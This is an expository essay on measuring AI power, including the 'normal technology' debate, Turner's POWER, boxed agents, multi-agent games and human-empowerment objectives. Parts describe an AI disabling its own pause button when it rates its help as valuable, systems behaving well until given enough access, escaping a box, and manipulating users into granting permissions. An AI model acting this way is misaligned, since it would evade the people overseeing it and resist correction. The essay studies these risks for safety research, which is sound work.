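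Most of Patel's essay is about how people gain power. He thinks it comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from brilliant scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he heads legitimate. If we define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Patel suspects that intelligence in this sense correlates with extreme power even less than height does. He accepts that an AI system could have a politician's skills and drives, but notes that developers currently make systems smarter by training them on tasks like coding.

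The comparison with height covers only humans, and abilities might vary much more between humans and machines than they do among humans. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about IQ and earnings in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that intelligence is a strong input even though charisma and appetite for risk also matter. These replies are right about the correlation, but they don't explain how intelligence leads to power, since even a brilliant analyst can't run a hedge fund until somebody hires her.

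Other replies say that AI systems would have ways to gain power that individual people lack. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argued that human projects need many people with different abilities, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. A single AI system could combine a physicist's understanding of technology with a politician's understanding of people, and thousands of copies could work together towards the same goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay published later the same month, adds that powerful people use great intelligence by hiring physicists. It says that people need courage and goals as well as intelligence to gain power. Computers, it argues, need no courage, will get their goals from people, and can hire both people and other AI systems.

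Copies can greatly improve the odds. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the door, a thousand copies trying independently have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, just enough to overtake the mediocre agent. But near-identical copies tend to fail in the same way. If they all try the same key, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, and the noise may alert the caretaker. The system can also hire people, but only if someone has already given it access to money and a way to make contracts, or it can obtain them itself.

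Patel expects something close to this. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the rest. Firms already have bank accounts, customers and legal standing. If AI systems run them, people will have given the systems these advantages. Patel's essay is therefore a good objection to the idea that a single brilliant AI will scheme its way to power, but not to the claim that AI systems will end up with power.

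### Whether people can withhold the route

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued, a year before Patel, that understanding AI's impact requires studying power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to alter the planet's climate.

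Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe as having two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably grow indefinitely, but they would rather prevent the first step than the second. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think nobody can keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, so they work on the second step by trying to ensure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

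They think this is feasible because organisations want evidence that a system is reliable before they trust it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Engineers can also limit a system's options with established rules such as *least privilege*, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs.

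A skilled system could still get around this if it could persuade people to give it control. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in some tests of AI persuasion, the subjects had nothing at stake, or only a £20 bonus that went to charity, so the results are weak evidence of whether a system could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

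The fullest published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It argues that intelligence can be compared even if it is ill-defined, just as size can. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger than both. The group also sees no reason why ability at persuasion or forecasting should stop at the level of the best humans, since people have repeatedly raised that level, for instance by identifying unusually good forecasters and then combining many forecasts.

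The AI Futures Project's argument about access matters more for the first link. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on cautious institutions such as courts and hospitals, but the AI Futures Project expects the least cautious adopters to determine the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also expects AI companies to use their newest models for their own research immediately, with little regulation to slow them down. This is good evidence that organisations control access less tightly than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, but weaker evidence that they hand over authority, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription.

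A record of good behaviour is also a limited safeguard. Testing systems in minor jobs screens out those that misbehave there, like the robot with the paperclips, but a system that behaves well until it has enough access would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call this an engineering problem and point out that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use AI to detect deception. Their case therefore depends on whether such checks can still catch deception as systems improve.

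The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary access controls can contain capable AI systems. It compares them to good passwords, which protect people from common criminals but not from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have good computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The analogy works only for AI systems that outmatch their overseers by a similar margin, and the two sides mainly disagree about whether there will be any.

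Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true by definition, because the comparison credits every improvement in the machine to the human using it. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest chess computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage in chess to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with examples of AI performance that speed alone doesn't explain, such as predicting protein structures and proving theorems, including an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

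We can tell whether the person or the program has power over the results by replacing each one's goal separately and checking whether the results change to match, regardless of how much the person contributes. If the results would follow a change in her goal, she has power over them, even if the program does all the work. Even if she still signs the forms, the program has the power if the results would follow a change in its goal against her wishes.

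### Dividing by resources

The confusion that misled Patel had come up almost 18 years earlier. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a score for how strongly an agent steers the world towards what it prefers. We count the possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, then divide by the total number of possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. *Optimization power* is the number of times we have to halve 1 to reach that chance, measured in bits. An agent that gets the best of eight outcomes has 3 bits, and one that gets a one-in-a-million outcome has about 20. The score uses only the order of the agent's preferences, so it avoids the arbitrary reward scales that affect POWER.

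Yudkowsky ended by describing intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that it was unclear how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Later commenters gave examples. A village idiot who is told the password to a huge abandoned bank account can steer the world more than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A vastly intelligent AI with sensors but no means of acting can't steer anything, so its score would be zero.

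Yudkowsky (2008) partly answers this question in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, so that it reflects how well an agent uses what it has. Undivided optimization power measures the agent's raw impact. He grants that when two equally intelligent agents compete, the one with more resources usually wins.

We can test this proposal on the two halls. The able agent always gets the best room, which is worth 1 bit in the small hall and 3 bits in the large one. The mediocre agent picks blindly in the small hall and averages half a bit. In the large hall, it finds the best room half the time and usually comes close otherwise, averaging 2.34 bits.

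| Agent and hall | Bits | Bits per room in the hall | Bits per room compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, 2 rooms | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Able, 8 rooms | 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mediocre, 2 rooms | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre, 8 rooms | 2.34 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The undivided bits confirm Hanson's objection, since the mediocre agent in the large hall scores higher than the able agent in the small one. If the resource is the number of rooms in the hall, dividing by it corrects the ranking, and the able agent scores higher in either hall. But in a hall with 64 rooms, the able agent gets 6 bits, or 0.09 per room, which is less than the mediocre agent gets per room in the small hall. The number of rooms grows faster than the bits, so division penalises an agent for being in a good position.

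If the resource is the number of rooms an agent *compares*, the mediocre agent ties in the small hall and wins in the large one. Each extra room helps, but by less than the one before, so this version gives higher scores to agents that stop early. The phrase "resources used" fits this reading at least as well as the other, and this reading gives the wrong answer.

Hanson replied that dividing "really won't do". He wanted a *production function*, an economist's formula for how output depends on each input and on the features of whatever uses them. The hard part, he said, was to identify which of these count as intelligence. In the example, the formula for reward is simple. An agent that compares a share s of n rooms averages

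sn/(sn + 1)

The reward depends only on the product of s and n. An agent that compares half of 16 rooms gets exactly as much as one that compares all of 8, so we can't tell from rewards alone whether an agent succeeds because it is thorough or because its building has many rooms. To find out, we have to know the number of rooms or move the agent to another building.

Yudkowsky conceded in the follow-up that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He also doubted that market prices could be used to value different resources, because traders have to work out those prices and may do it badly. He settled for comparing agents that have the same resources, even if this leaves some pairs unranked. That works for the halls, because the able agent wins in both. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly scores every agent on the same environments, but it then adds up the results to rank every pair.

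A tester still has to decide whether to count the computing budget as part of the agent or part of its position. If comparing rooms takes computing time and both agents get the same amount, the able agent may lose its advantage, which came only from looking at more rooms. Thoroughness is part of a person's ability, but an AI system's owner can often make it more thorough by paying for more computation.

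### Does a boxed agent already have the power?

Rob Miles raised a different difficulty after Turner's 2020 talk. A boxed agent seems to gain power when it gets out, but if it already has a good plan for getting out, it seems to have that power while still in the box.

With optimal value, it does. Suppose a perfect agent can leave the box in k steps with certainty, and rewards are never negative. One policy open to it is to leave and then do whatever is best outside. Optimal value is at least as high as the value of any one policy, so for every goal R,

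V\*(inside, R) ≥ γ^k × V\*(outside, R)

If γ = 0.999 and escaping takes ten steps, the agent's value inside the box is already at least 99 per cent of its value outside. For the same reason, a single step can raise expected POWER by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If power means optimal value, "a capable system would gain power" is a strange claim. If a reliable escape exists, a patient agent already has nearly all the power, even if nobody could ever find the escape, and if no escape exists, the agent can't gain that power by leaving. Power-seeking still makes sense on this measure, because Turner and colleagues define it by comparing actions. But the perfect agent keeps power it had all along, whereas in the risk argument, a system starts with little power and ends up with a lot.

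Turner, who posted the talk as TurnTrout, called this "the big issue" with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect to gain power on balance, just as nobody can expect new evidence to make them more confident, because they should then be more confident already. An agent sees its power rise or fall when something surprises it, especially if the agent isn't optimal. If escape is too hard for the agent, or it thinks so, and somebody then lets it out, it will find itself with much more power.

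Suppose, for example, that the able agent can't open the locked door but thinks there is an even chance that the caretaker will. Its expected reward is 0.78. This rises to 0.89 if the caretaker opens the door and falls to 0.67 if he walks past. The gain and loss are both 0.11 and equally likely, so the expected change is zero.

To describe a gain that isn't just luck, we need a combined score, such as Turner and colleagues' POWER_pol, which uses the policies an agent would actually find. Suppose a keypad opens the door and the agent doesn't know the code. Its score is 2/3. If it works out the code, its score rises to about 8/9 before it touches the keypad. So the answer to Miles's question is yes. An agent already has the power if it has a workable plan that it would carry out whenever the plan served its goal. Its score hardly changes when it uses the plan to change its position.

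The danger rose when the agent learned the code, although nothing in the building had changed, so guards who watch for an escape are watching for the wrong event. A new round of training could have the same effect. The guards may notice only when the door opens, because they based their estimate of the agent's power on what they thought it knew.

### Capabilities and affordances in audits

AI auditors have made a similar distinction for practical reasons. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, separates a system's *absolute capabilities* from its *available affordances* in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours the system could exhibit. Available affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings provide, such as internet access, and they determine which capabilities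 the system can use at present.

Affordances therefore belong to the situation and absolute capabilities to the agent, although Apollo treats capabilities as a set of behaviours and doesn't average them into a score. This distinction leads to one of Apollo's key policy recommendations, which is that auditors should examine proposed changes to a system's affordances even if the system itself stays the same. For example, connecting an old model to a payment system can matter more than replacing the model with a better one.

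A later Apollo report puts even more weight on the system's surroundings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. They suggest that policymakers begin with factors outside the system: where and why people deploy it, its affordances, and its permissions. For example, a connection to a bank's payment system is an affordance, and authority to send up to £500 without asking anyone is a permission.

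They recommend asking whether a task needs a given affordance, and then considering every action the affordance could enable. This is close to a situation score, because the answer doesn't depend on which system gets the access. It is also sensible when capability tests are unreliable, since no agent can achieve more from a position than the best possible policy could. But the best possible policy may achieve far more than the actual system could, so a deployer who always plans for it will refuse a lot of useful access.

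A limit on the program's permissions lowers the situation score only if it is technically enforced. If the bank's software blocks payments above £500, the program can't make them. If the program is only instructed not to make them, it still can, and the bank is relying on it to comply. The situation score therefore stays the same.

Stix and colleagues also deal with Miles's problem, though they don't discuss it. They call society vulnerable once advanced AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, or *could independently acquire* them. They warn in particular that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. The trust that Patel describes as a source of power could then help a system escape its restrictions.

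Regulators now ask about both the agent and its position. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in 2025, tells companies that sign it to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances when they identify systemic risks, which include loss of control. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, a proposal for defence and intelligence agencies, uses the errors a system makes on benchmarks for national security work to determine which affordances and permissions deployers should restrict.

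Apollo's advice to audit changes in access fits the numbers for the halls. Replacing the mediocre agent with the able one in the small hall raises the average reward by 0.17. Keeping the mediocre agent and opening the door to six more rooms raises it by 0.30. An auditor called in only for new models would miss the larger increase.

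## How to measure power when several agents act

When several agents act, the next state depends on what all of them do, so calculating one agent's POWER requires specifying the other agents' policies.

Suppose the bridge in the courier's town becomes a drawbridge with a keeper. Under the original rules, where the job ends at the first delivery, the market square had an average optimal value of 0.84. The streets are the same, but the value now depends on the keeper, because a courier who finds the bridge raised loses the job.

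| What the keeper does | Average optimal value at the square |
|---|---|
| Lowers the bridge whenever a courier needs it | 0.84 |
| Raises the bridge whenever a courier needs it | 0.30 |
| Raises the bridge for paying boats, on half of all days | 0.57 |

### Teammates who help, oppose or suit themselves

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos describes the same three cases for a team project. Your teammates might do exactly what you ask, which gives you the most POWER the project allows. They might sabotage whatever you try, which gives you the least. Usually their goals partly overlap with yours. Stavrianos models this last case as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's.

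The general definition covers games in which everyone chooses an action at the same time, and it takes the other players' strategies as given:

POWER of a player = average over her goals of [ the maximum over her actions of her expected reward, given the others' strategies ]

Turner, who supervised the project, explained in a comment on the post that the other players' strategies take the place of the state. He had first considered assuming that everyone else would try as hard as they could to block any goal the player chose, which would treat every keeper as the hostile one.

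The main theorem is about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' POWER is at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is a constant-sum game if a win gives 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, because the rewards always add up to 0. Each player has only one goal in this example, so there is no need to average over goals.

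| First player | Second player | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, either player could win every round by switching to paper, as long as the other kept playing rock. Each has the power to win, even though they can't both win. The same is true of two beginners at chess, because a perfect player could easily beat either of them.

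The theorem holds because, as with a single agent, each player's POWER is the reward she gets plus her average regret. The rewards add up to a constant, so total POWER exceeds that constant by the players' total regret.

Stavrianos concludes that players' collective POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve, because each player has fewer chances to exploit the others' mistakes. But the sum rises from 1 to 2 between the second row and the last, even though the first player switches from random play to paper and starts winning every round. It rises because paper is easy to beat. Total POWER falls when players become harder to exploit, which is different from winning more against a particular opponent.

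The theorem doesn't cover goals that are only partly opposed. At the other extreme, where all players want the same thing, Stavrianos suspects that good play gives everyone the highest POWER the game allows. The definition also omits the power to change other people's strategies. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and one can force the other to swerve by visibly tearing off their own steering wheel. The definition holds the other driver's strategy fixed, so tearing off the wheel only removes an option. Turner acknowledged this kind of power but left it out of scope.

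One reader at first found the theorem obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else. The same reader raised the practical problem that anyone using the definition has to work out what the other players will do.

### Unrelated goals and competition for positions

In 2022, Harris and Simon Suo published experiments on agents whose goals are unrelated rather than opposed. They simulated a human and an AI system on a grid and assumed that the AI learns much faster. The procedure had four steps.

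1. The human learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random.
2. The experimenters freeze the human's policies.
3. The AI learns the best policy for each of its own goals against each frozen human policy.
4. For every pair of positions, the experimenters average what each agent obtains over the pairs of goals.

The AI's POWER is therefore a situation score that counts the human as part of the situation. The human's POWER is a combined score, because the human's policies were optimal only while the AI moved at random.

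They began with a grid of nine cells, which gives 81 pairs of positions. When the two agents always had the same goal, they had the same POWER as each other at every pair of positions. The human scored slightly higher in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. With unrelated goals, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris calls this *instrumental misalignment by default*. Under one way of mixing identical and unrelated goals, the correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

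The same pattern appeared with unrelated goals in a 31-cell maze with 961 pairs of positions. The human's POWER was highest when it stood at a junction and the AI was in a dead end. Harris then added a rule that the two could not occupy the same cell. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart and reduced the conflict between their interests. With patient agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest just before it could do so.

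The result depends on what the goals were about. Each agent received a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so the human's goals partly concerned where the AI stood. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, and they could share cells, neither would have affected the other's POWER. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents with unrelated goals compete when those goals concern a shared world that both can change, but they don't show how common such competition is. Harris describes the evidence as anecdotal and notes that the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning.

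### Counting the goals a person could attain

The simulated human in these experiments plans perfectly for a world without a capable AI and then never adapts. Measuring how much power real people keep requires a better description of how they behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses such a description to build a score for one person in five steps.

1. List her possible goals. Each goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, and every state must satisfy at least one goal on the list.
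2. Model what she would do in pursuit of each goal, and what the AI system and other people would do.
3. For each goal, calculate her *capability* C, the discounted probability that she would attain it. C is 1 if the present state satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is the discount rate times the expected C at the next state, or 0 if the process has ended.
4. Raise each C to a power ζ (zeta), which must be greater than 1.
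5. Add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm.

individual power = log₂ [ sum over goals of C^ζ ]

Step 2 makes this a combined score. She need not act optimally in the model, which can include habits, mistakes and false beliefs about other people. The AI's policy stays the same whichever goal she pursues, because the AI doesn't know her goal.

An exponent ζ above 1 gives reliable control a higher score than unreliable control. If we leave the present state out of the list, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. If she instead chooses between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two outcomes, she has four goals with a capability of 1/2. With ζ = 1 this choice is also worth 1 bit, but with ζ = 2 the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is worth 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for symmetry. With that value, a free choice among four outcomes scores 2 bits, and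 she scores −2 bits if chance picks one of the four whatever she does.

An agent's capability to attain a goal must satisfy six axioms. It may depend only on how likely each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when she has no chance of attaining the goal, and 1 exactly when she has already attained it. Otherwise it depends only on the capabilities she might have at the next step and their probabilities. It changes continuously with those capabilities and rises when they rise. Prospects that two situations have in common don't affect which ranks higher. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest.

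Seven more axioms determine how to combine the capabilities:

- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities count, and it doesn't matter which goals they belong to.
- *Continuity and increase*: raising any capability raises power, without sudden jumps.
- *Independence*: a goal she can attain equally well in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
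- *Reliability*: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power.
- *Delay*: discounting every capability by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged.
- *Composition*: if two situations don't interact and each goal combines one aim from each, her power in the two adds up.

The first four require a sum over goals. Reliability and delay then require an exponent above 1, and composition requires the logarithm.

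For example, a woman is on the ground floor of a building whose lift serves three upper floors. She has four possible goals, each of which is to be on a particular floor. Ignoring the discount, she can attain all four for certain, so her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone then rewires the panel so that each button sends the lift to a different upper floor from the one on its label. The lift still reaches every floor, but if she presses the button for the upper floor she wants and gets out where the doors open, she always arrives at the wrong one. The only goal she still attains is to be on the ground floor, where she already is, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

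POWER would not change, because a perfect agent would know the new wiring. A real person might also work it out after a few rides and get her power back. The score reflects this only if the model includes her learning.

### Influence without attainment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about future states. In a deterministic environment, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, whether or not anyone wants them.

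The rewired lift still gives the woman 2 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig examine such differences in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, published in November 2026. They connect the two measures through *goal revelation*, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If no two goals can be satisfied together and all are equally likely, the quantities form a chain:

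a minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actual actions carry ≤ empowerment

High individual power therefore guarantees some goal revelation, and high goal revelation guarantees some empowerment. The reverse doesn't hold. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An AI can either block her goals and let her flip seven switches unrelated to them, or freeze the switches and let her attain any goal. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and about 3.7 bits with the goals, so an AI that maximised empowerment would give her the switches.

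Goal revelation fails in a different way. Suppose an interface gives a person whichever of two outcomes she wants 90 per cent of the time, and someone swaps the outcomes. An observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal as well as before, but she now gets the outcome she wants only 10 per cent of the time.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8 per cent of environments. Goal revelation and the minimum set by individual power agreed in 41.8 per cent, far more than the 2 per cent expected from two random picks among 50 states, though they liken the result to a coin flip. The state with the highest minimum ranked, on average, above about 96 per cent of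 the others for goal revelation, so near misses were also common.

So the measures are closely related in ordinary random environments, but choosing the wrong one can still change which state an AI aims for. The simulations also made the measures more likely to agree, because every outcome was a possible goal, nobody had rewired anything, and the simulated person always took the best action.

### One person's power and another's

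An AI that increases one person's power may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant into random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, measured as how much information the user's actual actions carry about future states. They checked whether the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

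The bystander lost influence in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When the assistant instead inferred the user's goal and helped with it, the bystander lost influence in 49 to 96 per cent. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

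Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved less.

A plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham prevent some of these trades with a different formula:

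aggregate power = −log₂ [ sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power) ]

If ξ (xi) is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, the sum in brackets is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much the other gains. In this case, therefore, taking away someone's last choice between two options always lowers the aggregate. If several other people could gain, ξ must be larger to give the same protection.

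### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose an AI decides how many buttons to give someone, each leading to a different goal. It models her as 11 times as likely to press the button she wants as any given wrong one, so with k buttons she presses the right one with probability 11/(k + 10). Her power for ζ = 2, counting only these goals, is as follows.

| Buttons | Power if she makes mistakes as modelled | Power if she never makes mistakes |
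|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.43 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 1.60 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 40 | 0.95 bits | 5.32 bits |

An AI that maximises her modelled power would offer ten buttons. If she never makes mistakes, this leaves her with 2 bits less power than forty buttons would. If she does make mistakes but the AI believes she never does, it would offer forty buttons and leave her with less power than ten would have given her.

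Overestimating her is the more worrying error, because it raises the AI's score without helping her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to "wishful thinking". The same could happen with an AI's estimate of its own usefulness. In their analysis, the AI usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because she would permanently lose its help. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.

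*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the proposal, with a deliberately unrealistic model in which a person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments, since she can plan better once it has excluded the actions she fears. The incentive may be useful, but the assumption makes the score a less accurate estimate of what she could achieve.

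They also tested this version in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing her goal. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the test didn't examine what would happen if the robot misunderstood a real person.

Checking the model against what people achieve can reveal such errors. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig propose using interaction logs to compare how often people attain the goals they pursue with how often those goals would be met by chance. They recommend this only for monitoring, because a system rewarded on its own measurements would have an incentive to corrupt them. The logs also have to record what people were trying to do, which may be hard to establish.

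### Who decides which goals count

The neutrality axiom gives every goal on the list the same importance. Suppose a list has 64 goals for different wallpaper patterns and one for leaving the house. Someone who can have any of the patterns but can't go out has log₂ 64 = 6 bits of power. Unlocking the door raises this to 6.02. Someone who can go out but has only one pattern to choose from has 1 bit. An AI that could add goals to the list, or divide them more finely, could raise its score without making anyone freer.

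Heitzig and Potham recognise that the list can be distorted and manipulated in this way. They suggest deriving it from the AI's model of the world, for instance by making every possible state a goal. Nobody can then edit the list separately from the model, but the score now depends on which states the model distinguishes. If it distinguishes 64 wallpapers and only one way of being outdoors, the score has the same bias as before.

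A fixed list offers some protection against manipulation. The score counts what a person could attain for every goal on the list, whichever one she holds, so an AI can't raise it just by persuading her to want something easy. Heitzig and Potham also consider a compromise in which the AI learns her likely goals and gives them more weight. That could make the AI more useful to her, but it would also give the AI an incentive to steer her towards goals that are easy to attain.
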